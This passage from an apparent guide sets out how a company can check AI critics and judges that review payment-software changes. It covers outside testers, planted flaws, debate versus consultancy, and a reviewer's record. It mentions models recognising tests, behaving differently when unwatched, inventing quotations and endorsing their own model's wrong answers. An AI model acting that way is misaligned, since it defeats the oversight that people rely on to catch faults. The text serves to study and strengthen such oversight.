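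The contract should specify the tester's access in as much detail as the fee. It should require the company to provide the exact version it plans to release, the instructions given to each AI copy, the logs of past reviews and a description of what training rewarded. It should also give the tester a minimum number of working days, counted from when the access works. If the company provides less than it promised, the tester should say so on the first page of the report.

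The tester should send the report to the release team and the committee at the same time. The company may correct factual errors in a separate reply but should not be able to rewrite the tester's conclusions. It may remove passwords, customers' data and attack instructions from any version it publishes. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a person named in the contract should read the full text and decide within a week. The tester also needs the right to say publicly that the published version is misleading, without revealing what the company removed. If a danger extends beyond the company, such as a flaw in software that banks also use, the contract should let the tester warn the affected parties or the authorities.

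The contract should specify in advance which findings stop a release. For the payment software, one reproducible double charge could be enough. The release team would then propose a repair, the tester would have a few days to say whether it works, and the committee would decide. If the report is late because the company delayed access, the release should wait too. Otherwise, the release team could avoid a bad result by slowing the test.

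The contract should let the company end it early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach, and should require the company to give the board that reason in writing. The tester should receive the full fee unless the tester caused the breach.

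## Testing the whole arrangement with known flaws

Even if an operator chooses its critic carefully, rewards it well and hires outside testers, it may still not know whether the critic stops any faults that would otherwise get through. The payment company can test this by running its proposer, critic and judge on *known flaws*, which are faults deliberately placed in the material. It can then measure what a second critic finds among the flaws the first one missed, and check whether verdicts still match the truth when the sides are swapped and whether the judge would have done as well without a critic.

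### Writing the flaws

The company's engineers can write some of the flaws, but they will mostly write ones they already know to look for. If none of them has considered what happens when the bank replies after a retry, the test will omit that fault and the critic's score will be too high. The company's own model has the same weakness, because it is unlikely to produce a fault that it cannot recognise. Outsiders should therefore write at least half of the flaws. These could be a payments specialist, engineers at a shop that uses the software, or another developer's model. If the critic finds 85 of 100 flaws written by insiders but only 55 of 100 written by outsiders, the company should trust the lower figure. Faults that reached customers in the past are also useful, because they don't depend on what anyone thought to include.

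Flaws made by a simple edit tend to be too easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to review hardware designs. Forty-two of the designs had two faulty versions, one with a bug that an AI code generator had produced and one with an artificial change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in 9 of 504.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger gap. The best of their five models had an F1 score of 0.85 on artificial bugs and 0.07 on real bug fixes from open-source projects. But the real changes were about twenty times as long, and the researchers extracted the bugs' locations automatically from the fixes, so length and scoring may explain much of the drop.

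Each test change should contain only one flaw, because models tend to stop looking after finding a few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 46% in files with nine.

Each faulty change also needs a matching version with the flaw repaired. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the sound designs. A detection should count only if the critic names the actual flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty, but gave the right reason for only 41% of them.

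Finally, someone should run both versions of every change to confirm that the faulty one fails and the repaired one works. Mahmud removed six of 120 pairs because the supposedly faulty design was sound, and those six had accounted for half of the apparent misses. Elasky and colleagues found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks. One test required three output files with the same name. In Elasky and Nakasako's earlier debates, a judge accepted wrong programs 90% of the time, which Elasky and colleagues attribute to such defects rather than to debate itself. A wrong answer key can also reward a critic for objecting to sound work.

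### What a second critic adds

Suppose the first critic misses 20 of 100 known flaws, a second copy of the same model finds 3 of those 20, and an outside model finds 12. These counts, called *detection among missed faults*, measure what each model would add as a second critic, which its total score can hide. *Beyond F1* (2026) compared three programs that scan AI model files for malicious code. One of them, Fickling, correctly flagged 60 families of files, but the other two together also flagged all 60.

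Song's experiment gives a less extreme example. The model that wrote the work found 56 of the 150 planted faults. Song reports that GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 faults the writing model had missed, while a second review by the writing model raised its own total by only 8.

The table shows how precisely the company would know each critic's true rate. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

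| Second critic | Found among 20 missed flaws | 95% interval | Found among 100 missed flaws, at the same rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 3 (15%) | 3–38% | 15 | 9–24% |
| Outside model | 12 (60%) | 36–81% | 60 | 50–70% |

Twenty missed flaws are enough to suggest that the outside model is better. Even if the two critics found none of the same flaws, chance would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 3 only about 3.5% of the time. But twenty are too few to show how much better it is. With no overlap, its advantage could be anywhere from about 13 to 77 percentage points, a range too wide to help much in deciding what to pay for it. The sample is also too small to show much about particular kinds of flaw. If five of the twenty involve timeouts and the outside model finds all five, its true rate on timeouts could still be as low as 48%. To collect 100 missed flaws from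 a critic that misses a fifth of them, the company needs about 500 known flaws.

Each candidate should also get the same number of runs. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models searched for 95 known security vulnerabilities. Four runs of the best single model found 65, and one run of each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, so using different models added little beyond repetition. Repetition did not help in Mahmud's test, where three models each judged every design five times and gave the same verdict every time on 93–94% of the designs. A search through a large program probably depends more on luck than a verdict on a short design does, so the company should find out how much repetition helps on its own changes.

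### Why agreement between critics misleads

The company also wants to estimate how many faults remain in real changes, where it has no list of known faults to check against. A common method is *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspection, with each inspector's list of defects serving as a catch.

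Suppose one critic finds 40 faults, another finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. Together they have found 47. The second critic found 28 of the first critic's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the faults, its 35 faults imply a total of

40 × 35 / 28 = 50,

so only 3 remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the critics find faults independently. Suppose there are 80 faults, and 30 of them are in a blind spot the critics share. The two lists would be the same as before, so the calculation would still estimate that 3 faults remain when 33 actually remain. In the extreme case, two copies of one model find the same 40 faults. The estimated total is then 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which implies that none remain, even if both copies missed others.

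Song's planted faults show how large the error can be. The writing model found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The formula estimates a total of about 102 faults, which would leave 17 unfound. There were actually 150, so 65 were unfound, even though the two reviewers were different models.

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate, but four copies of one model would still share their blind spots. When critics tend to miss the same faults, the company should treat the estimate as a lower bound, so a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking but a low one doesn't justify stopping. The estimate can also be too high if the critics specialise in different kinds of fault, because their findings then overlap less than they would by chance.

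### Swapping the sides

A judge can reach many correct verdicts by favouring one role. Suppose it sides with the critic on 45 of 50 faulty changes. If it also sides with the critic on 40 of the 50 repaired versions, it is mostly rewarding whoever attacks, whereas if it does so on only 5, its verdicts depend mostly on whether the change is faulty. For this test, the company has to make the critic attack every change and the proposer defend every change, even when they are wrong.

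The company should then run each case again with the speaking order reversed. The verdict should change when the flaw is repaired but not when the order is reversed. When Mahmud showed models a faulty design side by side with a sound version of the same design, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs after the two designs switched positions.

If the two sides are different models, they should also exchange roles. The judge might reject 45 of the 50 faulty changes when the company's model attacks, but only 25 when the outside model does. The verdict then depends heavily on which model attacks, and the company should find out whether the outside model missed the flaws or explained them badly. If both sides are copies of the same weights, exchanging them changes nothing, so the test only needs to vary which side speaks first and which side is right.

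### Comparing with consultancy and with the judge alone

The company should run the same changes in at least three ways: the judge sees only the change, the proposer also argues for it unopposed, and the judge also sees a critique. If the judge does equally well when it sees only the change, the critic adds work but no protection.

Elasky and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026 with their five pairings of models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a program could check. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure.

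| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 27% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 51% | 100% → 100% |
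| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 53% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 37% | 67% → 53% |

The critics endorsed between a fifth and a half of their own model's wrong answers. Debate still helped in three pairings, because the critics caught enough of the other wrong answers for the judge to do better than it did alone.

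In those three pairings, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate. So the company can probably save the cost of further rounds, but it should test this first. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic learned during training to invent quotations, and letting the proposer reply repaired much of the damage.

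*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, recommends checking two things before anyone relies on a critic. These are whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. In one example, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero as a special case and accepted the program.

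The figures for the judges' own checking come from another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and no human checked that model's consistency. The payment company can test more directly whether its judge verifies claims by adding false objections to some critiques, such as a claim that a line is missing when it is there, and seeing whether the judge rejects them.

The gain from a critic also depends on how well the operator sets up the judge alone. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate. An operator could therefore make its critic look more useful by comparing it with a badly instructed judge.

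Elasky and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-122B as proposer, critic and judge, which is the payment company's arrangement. Debate beat consultancy by 3.3 points under the original prompt and by 1.9 under the simpler one, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Compared with a judge that saw only the answer, a single critique added 4.6 and 5.7 points, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. So a critic can help a little even when the same model fills all three roles, although the five pairings suggest that the critic should be better than the judge.

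### Human judges

The payment company might also use a human judge. In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 English speakers recruited online. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded research and then lost interest. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then saw a debate or a consultancy session and answered again. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words.

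Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. Of the 80 in consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. But average confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after debate, from 58 to 68. The company should therefore count correct verdicts rather than ask its reviewers how confident they are.

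Human judges did better when their votes were combined. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, participants who discussed the question in a chat room after the debate did no better than before the discussion.

Results for AI judges varied widely. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which the researchers had instructed to hold false beliefs, dropped from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. An operator therefore can't assume a format that helps people will help its AI judge, or that more copies of the judge will correct its errors. The study used short factual questions, and no experts checked the statements, so the company still needs to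 test its reviewers on payment changes.

### What the test can miss

A critic may recognise a test and work harder on it, and some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching. The company can hide the known flaws among ordinary changes and use a separate lock to keep the flawed ones from going live. To check how well they are hidden, it can ask another model to tell 100 test changes from 100 ordinary ones. If that model is right much more than half the time, the critic may be able to tell them apart too. A result near half is encouraging but doesn't prove that the critic can't recognise the tests.

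Flaws written for the test will probably also be easier to find than natural ones, even when outsiders write them, because someone had to think of each one. The company should report its results on past customer faults separately, and use recent faults where it can, since the model may have seen older ones and their fixes in training.

The hardest limit to remove is that the operator may run the test itself. It could try ten versions of the critic's instructions and report only the best result, give the critic more computing time during the test than in daily use, or train the critic on the flaws. An outsider should therefore keep the flaws secret until the test and run them on the version the operator uses in daily work. Flaws the operator has already seen should not count in later tests. If the operator has to run the test, an outsider can repeat a random part of it, as the engineering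 colleges did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

### A record for the reviewer

A reviewer judging whether the opposition is real can ask for the record below. The thresholds are suggestions for ordinary payment changes and don't come from a study. The company should agree on them before it sees any results, and make them stricter where a missed fault could do severe harm.

| What to record | When to act |
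|---|---|
| Exact versions of the proposer, critic and judge, with their instructions and computing budgets | After any change to these, repeat the test |
| Number of known flaws, who wrote them, and the critic's score on each group's flaws | If outsiders wrote fewer than half, or the critic scores at least 10 points lower on theirs, obtain more outside flaws |
| Flaws the first critic missed, and how many of them each other critic found, with 95% intervals | With fewer than 100 missed flaws, treat the comparison as provisional; if a second critic finds under 20% of them, do not count it as a second check |
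| Flaws that every critic missed, by kind | If any could cause severe harm, hold changes of that kind for a specialist or a testing tool |
| False alarms on repaired changes | Above 10%, retrain or replace the critic |
| Verdicts that changed when the speaking order changed | Above 5%, run both orders and send conflicting verdicts to a person |
| Correct verdicts by the judge alone, after consultancy and after a critique | If the 95% interval for the critique's gain over the judge alone includes zero, do not rely on the critic |
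| False objections that the judge accepted | Above 10%, let the judge run the code, or replace the judge |
| Who ran the test, who had seen the flaws, and how many attempts the operator made | If only the operator ran it, have an outsider repeat a random fifth before anyone relies on the result |
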